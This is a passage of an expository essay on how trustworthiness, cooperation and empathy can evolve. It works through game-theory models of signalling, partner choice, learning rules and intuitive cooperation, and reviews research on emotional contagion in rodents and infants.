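If the honest share starts above 20%, it settles at 80%. At that share, owners do equally well whether or not they hire people who look dishonest. If they hire about 29% of those people, honest managers and thieves both average 1.86 points, so neither group grows relative to the other.

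A better signal produces a more honest population, but only a perfect signal would get rid of the thieves. When honest people are rare, they get no jobs, because an owner who sees an honest-looking stranger will assume that the signal is wrong. Something else has to make honest people fairly common before guilt can spread.

Reading the signal in this game takes no time or money, whereas real employers spend both on checking references. If thieves are rare, checking may not seem worthwhile, which gives thieves another way to survive. But Güth, Kliemt and Napel (2006), in *Population-Dependent Costs of Detecting Trustworthiness*, point out that people gossip about whichever type is rare. A single thief in a village is notorious, so finding out about him takes no effort or money. Checking is hardest when both types are common.

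People may not be able to read one another well enough for this to work. Experiments have not consistently found that they can, and buyers in a large anonymous market can't see the seller's face. Güth (2016), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, concludes that good conduct will survive only if people can detect trustworthiness, and sees an opening for organisations that keep track of how people behave online. A site like eBay could do this with ratings. A seller's record may well be easier to read than a seller's face, but a good rating doesn't show that the seller has a conscience, because someone without one would also send the goods if he needed the rating.

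### Hidden feelings and copied signals

Honest managers in the trust game cannot be exploited, because they act after the owner has trusted them. In the prisoner's dilemma both players move at once, so a kind player can end up with nothing. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, by Salahshour and Couzin (2025), shows that how much players care about their partner matters a great deal in such a game. They simulated players who inherit some degree of concern for their partner's payoff and can see how much their partner cares about theirs.

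Suppose again that a player values each point of a partner's payoff at w points of her own, and that mutual cooperation now gives each player 4.5 points instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged. A player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if w is above one ninth, and to defect against a defector if w is below one quarter. Someone with w = 0.2 therefore treats partners as they treat her. A selfish player who meets her gets 1, while another player like her can get 4.5. Someone with w = 0.5 cares more but does worse, because she keeps cooperating with people who exploit her.

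With the original reward of 3, no value of w works, because w must be above two thirds for a player to cooperate with a cooperator and below one quarter for a player to resist a defector. Both conditions can be met when the reward is above 4, and cooperation also evolved above that value in the simulations. So moderate concern can spread among selfish players if cooperation is valuable enough, but Salahshour and Couzin stress that their result depends on players being able to recognise one another's altruism.

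If nobody can see that an agent cares about others, its concern can change its own behaviour but not how others treat it. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, summarise a 2007 proof by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya about people who meet at random. Only efficient outcomes, meaning those with the highest total payoff, can last if everyone can see everyone else's preferences, but self-interested behaviour wins if nobody can. Alger and Weibull (2018), in their survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, similarly find that evolution favours pure self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is so large and well mixed that people with a rare preference almost never meet each other.

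In an example in Tu and Juang's *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018), mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma is unstable if players have any chance of seeing each other's preferences. Newcomers can defect against everyone else, and so lose nothing, but cooperate when they recognise each other. Game theorists call this a secret handshake. The example shows that universal defection can break down, but not that cooperation will last. Tu and Juang also cite Pardo's finding that outcomes like mutual defection become stable again if players misread each other's preferences often enough.

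Trustworthiness may survive even when nobody can see it. People tend to assume that others are like themselves, so honest people expect honesty and are less afraid to do business. Adriani and Sonderegger (2013) show that what they gain from extra trade can sometimes make up for what they lose by not cheating, so that honest and dishonest people coexist. The trade has to be quite profitable, though, and in the shop game it isn't profitable enough, even if honest people always hire and thieves never do. If a share h of people are honest and everyone is an owner as often as a manager, then compared with thieves, honest people gain 2h − 1 as owners and lose h as managers, and the loss is larger whenever there are any thieves.

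Visible honesty has a weakness, which is that thieves can gain by faking it. Suppose a manager steals like Viktor but blushes like Ruth, so that owners take him to be honest with probability q. He expects 3q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 2q points. With q at 0.8 he gets 2.6, compared with 1.8 for Ruth and 1.4 for an ordinary thief. Such mimics would spread until owners could learn nothing from whether a manager looked honest. *Recent Developments in Evolution*, a set of lecture slides, makes the same objection to the whole approach, arguing that whenever a visible unselfish preference does well, displaying it without having it would do even better.

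The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, whom Heller and Mohlin quote, conclude that the approach is incomplete until its models include the evolution of the signals themselves. Animals often copy one another's signals, and people can mislead others about their feelings. A signal that works attracts mimics and loses its value, so honest people then need a new one, perhaps in an endless cycle. Frank recognised the problem. A blush is a better signal than a promise because few people can blush on purpose, but the theory needs a reason why mimics never learned to. One possible answer is a signal that requires a sacrifice. The economist Ed Hopkins treats generous acts as sacrifices that bring better partners.

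Heller and Mohlin model how deception and preferences evolve together. Each person has a preference and a level of mental sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two people meet, the more sophisticated one may deceive the other about what she intends to do. If she fails, or if they are equally sophisticated, they see each other's preferences accurately.

An efficient outcome such as mutual cooperation is then stable if the gain from cheating is smaller than the effective cost of deception, which is the cost of being sophisticated divided by the chance of fooling a naive person. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, cheating a cooperator gains 2 points. If being sophisticated costs 0.5 points and fools naive people half the time, the effective cost is 1, so deceivers do well and cooperation collapses. If it fools them only one time in ten, the effective cost is 5 and cooperation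 is stable.

Another assumption of the model is that people who are good at deceiving others are also good at reading them, which makes sophistication much like cognitive empathy. This helps explain why cognitive empathy has such mixed effects, since Viktor needs the same skill to fool you that you need to see through him.

### Choosing whom to deal with

Kindness can also survive if kind people mostly meet each other. Relatives share traits, neighbours copy one another, and people choose their friends. Suppose that in the usual prisoner's dilemma everyone meets a person of their own type with probability r, and otherwise meets someone at random. In a population of cooperators, a rare defector meets another defector with probability r and a cooperator the rest of the time, and so expects

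1r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r.

The cooperators get 3, so they do better when r is above one half. This is the same threshold that δ had to reach in repeated play, because in both cases a defector has to face enough defection in return. Cooperators can also get started more easily than honest managers could. A few cooperators among defectors expect 3r points each while the defectors get 1, so the cooperators spread when r is above one third, without anyone needing to recognise anyone else or send a signal.

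Alger and Weibull showed in 2013 that when people tend to meet others like themselves, the preference that does best is that of a type they called *homo moralis*. Such a person gives weight 1 − k to their own payoff and weight k to the payoff they would get if the other person acted the same way. Facing a cooperator, *homo moralis* values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − k) + 1k, which is 5 − 4k. That is the defector's payoff above with k in place of r, so someone whose k equals r prefers the action with the higher payoff. Wang and Wu explain that this preference succeeds even when nobody can see it, as long as k equals r.

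The question "what if the other person did the same?" comes from Kant, and Karl, who called an ambulance on principle and felt nothing, might ask it. *Homo moralis* gives no weight to what the partner gets. So when similar agents tend to meet each other, selection can favour decent behaviour that doesn't come from concern for anyone, even if feelings aren't visible.

In Alger and Weibull's model, the tendency to meet one's own kind is fixed in advance. Wang and Wu let people choose their partners, and find that pure selfishness can fail because selfish pairs may get stuck with a poor joint outcome. Pure benevolence can fail too. If two flatmates are best off in total when one of them does all the cleaning, someone who cares only about the total will accept always being the one who cleans, and will end up worse off than her flatmate.

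If people can see each other's preferences, one kind of person does well by insisting first on the best combined outcome and then on her own share of it. For example, when her flatmate never cleans, she moves in with someone like herself and they take turns cleaning. The result is efficient and fair, although neither of them is especially generous.

But if preferences are hidden, she can't be sure that the new flatmate is like her, so she may stay where she is. The people who still do well are the ones Wang and Wu call "parochial efficient". They want the best total for themselves and their partner, but are satisfied only by dealing with their own kind. A partnership with an outsider is worth nothing to them, so they risk nothing by leaving it and end up with each other.

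This fits the experiments in which donors preferred their own group, and it is a reason to doubt that partner choice will make people decent to everyone. Someone who is kind only to her own group will be an excellent partner within it, but may walk past a cyclist from outside it who needs help. Strangers in trouble are poor partners anyway, because they need help and have little to offer.

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) studies an extreme case of this, in which the people who need help can never offer anything in return. Language models run simulated farms. Each farm grows either hops or barley, so farms have to trade to make beer. They then decide how much beer to give to humans and how much to use for expansion. Each farm follows a short list of written principles, which other farms can read before they agree to trade. Farms that give beer away expand more slowly.

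In this simulation, farms that simply shared soon lost out to selfish ones. Farms that also refused to trade with anyone who didn't share lasted longer, so refusing to deal with selfish partners helps, even when the sharing benefits outsiders. But sharing eventually collapsed among these farms too. The most durable principle was to share, and to exclude farms that didn't, only when enough others did the same.

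### A visible constraint without any feeling

Chassang remarks that designers can choose how visible an artificial agent's preferences are, whereas biology limits how much people can reveal about theirs. A designer could also build an agent that commits to an action without caring about others. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that in the usual models, agents always do what best serves their preferences, given what they expect others to do. If agents can instead commit to an action regardless of what they expect, caring about others is no longer the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

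*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models how such commitments might affect the people who use them. Everyone has an AI agent that plays a one-off prisoner's dilemma on their behalf. An ordinary AI can cooperate or defect. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, and it needs no feelings or preferences of its own. Each side sees which kind the other has chosen before play begins. A deposit that you forfeit if you break an agreement works in a similar way.

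In Ao and Wu's example, some people are selfish and the rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation. The material payoffs are the usual prisoner's dilemma values of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and mutual cooperation is worth 3 more points to a conditional cooperator, for a total of 6. If she expects her partner to cooperate with probability p, she values cooperating at 6p and defecting at 5p + (1 − p), so she cooperates only if p is at least one half. Since nobody can see who is selfish, even the conditional cooperators defect when they make up less than half the population.

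The moral AI changes this because another conditional cooperator who sees it knows that it will cooperate, and cooperates in return. If nobody else has one yet, a conditional cooperator who adopts it gains 5 points of satisfaction when she meets another conditional cooperator, because they both cooperate instead of both defecting. She loses 1 point when she meets a selfish person, who defects. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, adopting the AI is worthwhile when 5x is more than 1 − x, which means x is above one sixth. A visible constraint can therefore produce cooperation when x is between one sixth and one half, where goodwill alone could not.

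The moral AI also avoids the problem of mimicry, where a thief learns to blush but can still steal. A selfish person who adopts the AI can no longer defect, so selfish people in this model never adopt it.

Selfish people do profit from the moral AI, though, and they gain more than conditional cooperators do. Suppose that a third of the population are conditional cooperators. In equilibrium, 60% of them adopt the AI, or one person in five overall. Without the AI, everyone defects and gets 1 point. With it, everyone is at least as well off as before. Conditional cooperators get 1.16 material points on average, while selfish people get 1.8, because one time in five they meet someone who can't defect and take 5 points.

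If the preferences that earn more become more common, conditional cooperators become rarer, and fewer of them find the moral AI worth having. Their share stops falling at one sixth of the population, by which point nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects again. If nobody had introduced it, conditional cooperators would have remained a third of the population, because everyone would have earned the same and no preference would have spread.

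Guilt did better in the trust game because owners could refuse to hire people who looked like thieves, and because thieves were never in a position to exploit an honest manager. The moral AI, by contrast, cooperates with anyone, including people who have openly kept the option to defect. Ruth's guilt stops her from stealing, but it doesn't require her to trust Viktor with a shop of her own.

It is hard to say how much erosion to expect in practice. Ao and Wu claim that selfish people do better and so become more common, not that using the AI makes any individual more selfish. Such a shift would take much longer than the adoption of a new product, and upbringing or law could easily matter more.

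Ao and Wu also examine imperfect constraints. If people see each other's AI only some of the time, the moral AI attracts fewer users, so the decline in conditional cooperators stops sooner. In the example, if people saw it half the time, the decline would stop at one third instead of one sixth. If the constraint is always visible but occasionally fails, users keep the benefit of looking committed and sometimes get to defect. The moral AI then stays attractive for longer, and conditional cooperators become even rarer.

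The most promising change is to let people refuse a partner after seeing the partner's AI. In one equilibrium, everyone then adopts the moral AI, including the selfish, and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Everyone gets 3 points, and conditional cooperators no longer fall behind. The selfish care no more about others than before, but they now have to cooperate to find a partner. Other equilibria still favour the selfish, so the right to refuse makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

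## Concern for others as a learned rule of thumb

In models of visible commitment and partner choice, people inherit their preferences or copy them from others who do well, and they already know how to act on those preferences. A learner, by contrast, has to find out what works by trial and error, and may settle into a habit that leaves everyone worse off. Concern for others might help a learner even if nobody can see it, because someone who wants a partner to do well will try things that a selfish learner would reject.

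### Two ways to learn

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, tested this by simulating pairs of learners. Suppose the players in their main example are Hume's two farmers, with crops to bring in every week. A day's help takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other farmer 2, so each gets 1 point a week if both help and 0 if neither does.

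A farmer's strategy is a set of five probabilities: the chance of helping in the first week, and the chance of helping after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous week (both helped, only this farmer helped, only the other farmer helped, or neither helped). The farmers start with random strategies and improve them in small steps. At each step, one farmer compares the present strategy with a slightly different one, in which no probability changes by more than 0.1, assuming that the other farmer keeps the same strategy.

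A selfish learner adopts the new strategy only if it raises his own payoff. The alternative rule, "fairness-mediated team learning", has two goals. A team learner sometimes adopts the new strategy only if it raises the two farmers' total payoff, and sometimes only if it narrows the gap between them. The probability that she goes by the total is

e^(−g²/2σ²),

where g is the present gap between their payoffs and σ is her tolerance for inequality, which McAvoy and colleagues set at 0.1 for this game. When the payoffs are equal, she always goes by the total. With a gap of 0.1 she does so 61% of the time, and with a gap of 0.3 only 1% of the time, so a team learner who is falling behind cares almost entirely about closing the gap.

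Only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended up helping each other, and most of the rest stopped helping altogether. When a selfish learner met a team learner, more than 99% of pairs ended up helping each other.

Two selfish farmers who never help, whatever the other does, are stuck. Each would lose points by becoming more helpful, so each rejects any change in that direction. A team learner in that position accepts the change, because her neighbour gains 2 points for each point she loses. She then falls behind him, so she starts trying to close the gap, which limits how often she helps a neighbour who keeps refusing. Her strategy keeps changing in this way until she happens on one in which she helps much more often after he has helped.

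That changes what is best for him. Suppose she helps with probability x in the week after he has helped, and with probability y in the week after he has refused. Each time he helps, he loses 1 point and raises his expected gain from her next week by 2(x − y) points. Helping therefore benefits him once x − y is above one half, and from then on he will learn to help even if he is selfish. For a while she has fewer points than she started with, but both end up better off.

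This is a good reason for a learner to keep its concern for others even when a particular step brings it no benefit. If she had dropped the goal of helping as soon as it lost her points, she would never have reached the strategy that made him cooperate.

Both of her goals are necessary. In the simulations, learners who cared only about the total mostly ended up helping selfish partners who gave nothing back. Those who cared only about fairness got equal payoffs, but often low ones. Learners who combined fairness with self-interest did little better than selfish learners.

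### Where team learning fails

Team learning works less well in some other games. These are the shares of pairs that reached roughly the best total payoff:

| Game | Two selfish learners | One selfish learner and one team learner |
|---|---|---|
| The farmers' game | 6% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma in which taking turns is best | 5% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma in which one-sided cooperation lowers the total | 3% | 20% |
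| Stag hunt in which one-sided cooperation raises the total | 63% | 90% |
| Stag hunt in which one-sided cooperation lowers the total | 38% | 60% |

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is best if your partner does the same, but you go hungry if he doesn't. In the version in the last row, two hare hunters get 2 points each, or 4 in total. If one of them switches to the stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 3, so the total falls to 3. A team learner therefore stays with the hares. Having a team learner in the pair makes it less likely that they will settle on hares, but she can't get them out once they have. One kind partner can rescue a pair only if her kindness does some good even when it isn't returned, which also explains the poor result in the third row.

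McAvoy and colleagues also let the learning rules compete, so that rules whose users did well became more common. The outcome in the farmers' game depended on how long a pair had to learn before anyone counted their points. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won, because team learners had given help but not yet received any. After about 60 steps, team learning took over even if only one learner in a thousand used it at first. In between, whichever rule started out common enough won. So selfish learning wins if learners change their rules as fast as they change their strategies.

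In every game, a selfish learner scored at least as many points as the team learner it was paired with. Selfish learning still died out in the farmers' game because selfish learners did badly with each other, while a team learner did well with almost anyone. Team learning has no such advantage in games where two selfish learners reach the highest possible total, even if one of them takes most of the points.

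A team learner also needs some cognitive empathy. She needn't know her partner's exact payoff, but she must be able to tell whether a change would raise the total or narrow the gap between them. The simulated learners always judged this correctly. Real people sometimes exaggerate their troubles, and a farmer who did so could presumably get more help than he gave. The simulations also set σ separately for each game, at a value that suited the team learner, although a single value gave broadly similar results.

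There is some evidence that people learn more like team learners than selfish ones. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which German students played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer program. One program was generous. Another was extortionate, earning three cents above the mutual defection payoff for every cent the student earned above it. Students would have earned the most against both programs by always cooperating, so selfish learners should have learned to cooperate with both. Students cooperated 31% of the time at first. By the end, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% with the extortionate one.

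That looks like a taste for fairness, but some students may have refused to cooperate in the hope of forcing their opponent to offer better terms, as a selfish bargainer would. The difference between the two programs disappeared when students knew they were playing a computer. This fits either explanation, because people are unlikely to resent a program or expect to pressure it into changing.

### When to stop and calculate

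An agent needs time and attention to work out whether being kind will benefit it. In a model that Adam Bear and David Rand published in 2016, this makes kindness a sensible habit. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) extended the model.

In the model, an agent who cooperates gives up c, and the other person gains b. A share p of encounters are repeated, or have other consequences such as a damaged reputation, so that it is best to cooperate with someone who cooperates. The rest are one-off, and defecting in them always leaves the agent better off. An agent can act on habit, which treats all encounters alike, or stop to work out which kind it is in. Stopping sometimes has almost no drawback and sometimes a large one, for instance when there is little time to decide.

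Suppose that everyone else cooperates by habit. An agent that does the same gains b − c in each repeated encounter and loses c in each one-off encounter. A habit of defecting would get it nothing from the repeated encounters and lose it nothing in the others. So cooperation is the better habit when

p(b − c) > (1 − p)c,

which simplifies to p > c/b.

Now suppose the agent can also stop and think. Thinking doesn't change what it does in a repeated encounter, but leads it to defect in a one-off encounter, which saves it c. It doesn't know which kind of encounter it faces until it has thought, so thinking saves it c(1 − p) on average, and it should stop to think only when thinking reduces its payoff by less than that.

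If p = 0.8 and c = 1, thinking is worthwhile when it costs less than 0.2. Suppose that the cost of thinking is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. The agent's behaviour then depends on that maximum:

| Highest cost of thinking | How often it stops to think | How often it helps in one-off encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 20% |
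| 0.2 or less | Always | Never |

As thinking becomes easier, this agent treats people it will meet again the same way but becomes less and less kind to strangers. The injured cyclist is a stranger, so she is better off with onlookers who find it hard to think on the spot. The habit exists only because calculation takes effort, so an agent that could calculate with very little effort might not need such habits at all.

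However, thinking also has to be accurate. Suppose that b is 4 and that thinking gives the right answer nine times in ten. It saves the agent 1 point in each one-off encounter that it recognises, for an average gain of 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18 points per encounter. But in one out of ten repeated encounters, the agent mistakes a useful partner for a stranger, defects and loses 3 points, for an average loss of 0.8 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.24. The agent would do better never to act on such calculations, even if they took no effort. Bear and colleagues find that agents then cooperate with everyone, because wrongly cheating a partner loses more points than wrongly helping a stranger.

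Habits can also vary with the situation. If an agent's first impressions are good enough at telling repeated encounters from one-off ones, it may do best to cooperate on impulse when an encounter seems repeated, defect on impulse when it seems one-off, and think when it has time. Bear and colleagues give the example of people who use accent or skin colour to guess who is likely to return a favour. They may snub an outsider who would have made a good partner, and stopping to think can correct the mistake. So thinking does not always make people less cooperative. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation (2017)* also disputes the 2016 model's conclusion that natural selection never favours people who think in order to overrule a selfish impulse.

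Another important limit of the model is that a population in which everyone defects by habit and never thinks is also stable, whatever the values of p, b and c, because a lone cooperator gains nothing there. With b at 4 and c at 1, selection favours the kind habit once about 30% of encounters are repeated. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* finds that the kind habit does better still when agents do not all mix freely.

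Experiments give the theory moderate support. Researchers can push people towards intuition by hurrying or distracting them. Bear and colleagues cite Rand's meta-analysis of 67 such experiments, in which deliberation reduced cooperation where defecting always paid more, and had no effect where cooperating could pay. APS's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* quotes Rand emphasising this contrast. A later experiment, reported in *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (Costa, Arantes and Keating, 2022), fits the theory less well. People played many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and intuition seemed to favour cooperation in the first 50. If the later rounds gave players a reason to cooperate, the theory would predict little difference between intuition and deliberation. Costa and colleagues also describe the earlier results as mixed.

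### Helping without asking the price

Bear and colleagues assume that nobody can see whether someone else is thinking. In real life people often can, and they mind. If you ask a friend to read a draft and she says "of course", you feel differently about her than if she first asks how many pages it has. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this with a game in which an envelope states how strong the helper's temptation is to let her partner down. She can look inside before deciding whether to help. Her partner sees whether she looked and whether she helped, then stays or leaves.

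Suppose a helper gets 1 point from each round in which she helps, and there is an 80% chance of another round as long as her partner stays. The relationship is then worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points to her. Letting her partner down would get her 2 points on nine days out of ten, but 10 points on the tenth, perhaps because someone has offered her a bribe.

If she looks in the envelope, she will help on ordinary days, but on the tenth day she will take the 10 points and lose the relationship. If she doesn't look, all she knows is that letting her partner down gets her

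0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8

points on average. This is less than 5, so she helps every time. In general, not looking can be stable when the relationship is worth more than the *average* temptation, whereas someone who looks will help reliably only if it is worth more than the *largest* temptation.

She would still like to look, so her partner has to give her a reason not to. Suppose he gains 1 point when she helps and loses 20 when she lets him down. If she helps only on ordinary days, he gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points a round on average, and would be better off alone. He therefore leaves anyone who looks, even if she goes on to help, so she doesn't look. When Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations that learn or evolve, this arrangement often emerged without anyone reasoning it out, although populations in which nobody helps were also stable. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated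 Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) argues that refusing to look also makes people more attractive as partners when the game isn't repeated.

This differs from saving thought, because the helper has a reason to keep the envelope shut even when calculating would take no effort. It also differs from Frank's theory, in which a visible emotion takes away the option to cheat later. Here she could cheat at any time, and this theory requires only that she can't look without being noticed. Hoffman and colleagues think this assumption is more realistic, because questions and hesitation tend to reveal that someone is calculating. But many people can silently work out how much they would give up by doing a favour, and anyone who can do that undetected gets the trust without earning it.

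In a variation of the game that bears directly on decent conduct, the envelope would also show whether the two will ever meet again. People who have learned never to look would then treat a stranger on a train as well as they treat a neighbour. This habit would come from a reputation for not caring which situation one is in, whereas the habit in Bear and Rand's model comes from confusing the two situations.

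Experiments support part of this account. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet at once than of someone who hesitated. In other experiments, by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, people could check what helping would cost them before deciding whether to help. They checked less often when others could see whether they checked, and those who helped without checking were more trustworthy.

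Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the design in a preregistered study, *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*. After the first player decided whether to help, a second player chose how much money to entrust to them. Helpers who had not checked the cost were again more trustworthy, but the evidence that second players trusted them more was mixed. The mixed evidence matters because the helper in the envelope game keeps the envelope shut only because looking would drive her partner away. If partners don't reliably reward people for not looking, the signal may be accurate but of little benefit to the helper.

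The same pattern didn't hold for people who decided to punish a wrongdoer. Engeler and Raihani had also expected people to distrust a helper who checked how much good the help would do, and to approve of a punisher who checked how much harm the punishment would do, but those results were inconclusive. Considering what one would give up should differ from considering the effect on someone else. Nobody would think less of Ruth for checking whether the cyclist's wrist was broken, but they might if she checked her diary before helping.

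### An adjustable weight on the other's payoff

None of these models varies how much an agent cares while leaving its other abilities alone. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, did this with simulated agents that play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each agent predicts what its partner will do next from what has happened so far. It then scores each of its own options as

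(1 − λ) × its own expected payoff + λ × its partner's expected payoff,

and usually picks the one with the higher score. A λ of 0 is complete selfishness, and at 1 the agent cares only about its partner. When both agents had the same λ, they cooperated with each other in these shares of rounds:

| λ | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.1% |

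The steep rise around 0.4 follows from the payoffs. An agent with a λ of 0.4 values each of its partner's points at 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of one of its own, which is the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator. Between 0.2 and 0.4, an agent would rather cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, so two such agents rarely cooperate at the same time. The rise would come at a different weight with other payoffs, so the 0.4 figure does not show how much people need to care about others.

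Albarracin and colleagues found that cognitive empathy, here the ability to predict a partner's behaviour, did not produce cooperation without concern for the partner. Two selfish agents with the full ability to learn what kind of partner they faced never both cooperated in the same round, and both defected in 96% of rounds. Two agents with the same ability and a λ of 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. The agents looked only one move ahead, though, and a selfish agent with more foresight can have good reason to cooperate in a repeated game.

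Looking further ahead made agents more cooperative when their partner responded to what they did. Against a partner that copied their previous move (tit-for-tat), agents with a λ of 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when they looked one move ahead and 95% of the time when they looked two moves ahead, because they could then see that the partner would repay them. Against partners like themselves, who hardly responded to their moves, looking further ahead made them slightly less cooperative.

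One-sided empathy badly hurt the agent that had it. An agent with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner who defected, and it finished every round about 5 points behind. Learning about the partner didn't help. Against a partner that always defected, the agent predicted the defection almost perfectly but cooperated anyway, getting nothing while the partner got 5. Cooperating was still the better choice by the agent's own standards, because it valued its partner's 5 points more than the 1 point it would have got by defecting.

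McAvoy and colleagues' team learner avoids this because she shifts from concern for the total to fairness when she falls behind. Albarracin and colleagues suggest a similar next step, lowering λ when a partner doesn't reciprocate. Because they fixed λ in advance, their simulation shows what happens if agents care about each other, but not that they would learn to.

λ doesn't represent a feeling either. Albarracin and colleagues say that it stands for concern and that they did not model shared emotion. The other models don't represent feelings either. They show that it can be useful to give weight to other people's payoffs, or to help by habit without calculating, but not that it is useful to *feel* anything. Karl could follow any of these rules, and some don't even require concern. Bear and Rand's agent helps strangers because it hasn't stopped to work out that it could get away with refusing.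 In *Perceptual Rationality* (Salahshour, 2025), agents contribute to a common fund if they wrongly believe that each contribution will benefit them personally.

Feelings could still be a good way to build such rules into an animal. Sympathy comes quickly and without calculation, and people who feel it may find it hard to consider calmly what they might lose by helping. But to test whether the feeling adds anything, researchers would have to compare agents that follow the same rule with and without the feeling, and none of these simulations does that.

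## How a mind comes to feel with others

Tobias felt the cyclist's fright and pain although no car had touched him. The simulated players who gave weight to a partner's payoff cooperated without any such feeling, so the feeling needs its own explanation. There are five main candidates. Evolution may have built a mechanism for sharing feelings, or children may learn to share them. The feeling may also be a side effect of how we predict other people, or of how a brain learns what is good for it. Finally, evolution may have made other people's happiness rewarding in itself. These explanations have very different implications for nonhuman minds.

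### An inherited mechanism

Many researchers assume that humans and some other animals inherit a tendency to catch each other's feelings. The best-known version of this idea is the perception-action model, which Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal proposed in 2002. In this model, seeing another animal in distress automatically activates the observer's own circuits for distress, and the observer's body starts to react in the same way. A parent who reacts to an infant's distress with distress is more likely to care for it than one who reacts with aggression, and an animal that catches its neighbours' fear gets early warning of danger. Genes that promoted such reactions could therefore have spread among early mammals, whose young needed care.

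*Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* (Keysers and Gazzola, 2023) reviews evidence that rats and mice show signs of fear and pain when they witness another animal's fear or pain. These reactions depend on the cingulate cortex, amygdala and insula, which are also central to human empathy. *Oxytocin enhances observational fear in mice* (Pisansky, Hanson and colleagues, 2017) reports that mice become fearful when a familiar mouse is in distress, and that oxytocin, a hormone involved in parental care, made males react to the distress of strangers as well. We would expect this effect of oxytocin if sharing feelings grew out of caring for the young.

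Genes could affect how strongly an animal shares feelings without supplying the link between seeing fear and feeling it. A hormone that made a mouse pay more attention to strangers would make it catch more of their fear, even if the mouse had learned that link. Twin studies suggest that genes contribute to differences in human empathy, but their measures mix catching a feeling with recognising it.

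### Learning to match

Cecilia Heyes argues in *Empathy is not in our genes* that we learn to connect the outward sign of a feeling with the feeling itself by association, much as a dog learns that a bell means food. If the two regularly occur together, the brain links them, and later the sign alone can bring on the feeling.

A baby who cries from hunger hears herself crying while she feels distressed, so she can learn on her own to link the sound with the feeling. But she can't see her own face, so she needs other people to show her what her feelings look like. When she is pleased and her father smiles back at her, she sees a smile while feeling pleasure. People also learn from reacting to the same event together. A football fan feels disappointed when her team misses a goal, and sees the people around her wince.

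Babies get plenty of this experience. Heyes cites studies in which Western infants spent about 65% of their waking hours face to face with a caregiver. The two matched each other's behaviour about once a minute, and in 79% of cases the adult was copying the baby. If a baby is awake ten hours a day, the adult would copy it about 300 times a day. Children of depressed mothers, who get less of this mirroring, also show less empathy, though depression changes much else in a home.

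The usual evidence for an inherited mechanism is that newborns cry when they hear another newborn cry. But they have already heard themselves cry while distressed, so they could have learned to associate the two, and the details fit Heyes's account fairly well. Newborns cry more at another newborn than at an older baby, whose cries sound less like their own. In one study they cried most at recordings of themselves, which is odd if the reaction evolved for responding to others. A later study found the opposite, but those babies had produced the recorded cries only 30 seconds earlier, so the sound was less novel to them. Evidence that newborns copy facial expressions would be harder for Heyes to explain, but a study that tested more than 100 infants on 11 gestures found that newborns did not copy them.

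The theory also predicts that animals will catch a feeling more readily if they have had it themselves. Heyes cites experiments, including the one in *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*, in which rats froze in response to another rat's electric shocks only if they had been shocked before. In *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice*, mice that had been shocked before froze as much for strangers as for cagemates, which might be expected if they had learned from their own reactions rather than their companions'.

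However, Packheiser, Soyman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Audible pain squeaks can mediate emotional contagion across pre-exposed rats* that rats and mice that have never been shocked also freeze somewhat if the other animal gets many strong shocks. A shock may also simply leave a rat jumpy, so that it overreacts to everything.

Packheiser and colleagues tried to find out whether rats that have been shocked react to squeaks because the shocks made them jumpy or because they learned to associate squeaks with pain. Rats squeak when shocked, so they could learn this from their own squeaks. The researchers gave rats a painful laser pulse or a mild shock, both too weak to make most of them squeak, and played a recorded squeak either at the same moment or at another time. Rats that heard the squeak during the pain later reacted to squeaks no more than the others did. But both groups reacted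 less than rats that had received ordinary shocks, so the pain may have been too weak to teach them anything.

They also describe an earlier experiment that gives Heyes better support. Frightened rats freeze, which makes them silent. Rats that had received shocks and frozen in response later showed fear when they heard another rat stop moving. Rats that had received shocks but could not freeze at the time didn't. Only the first group had experienced silence together with fear, though both had reason to be jumpy.

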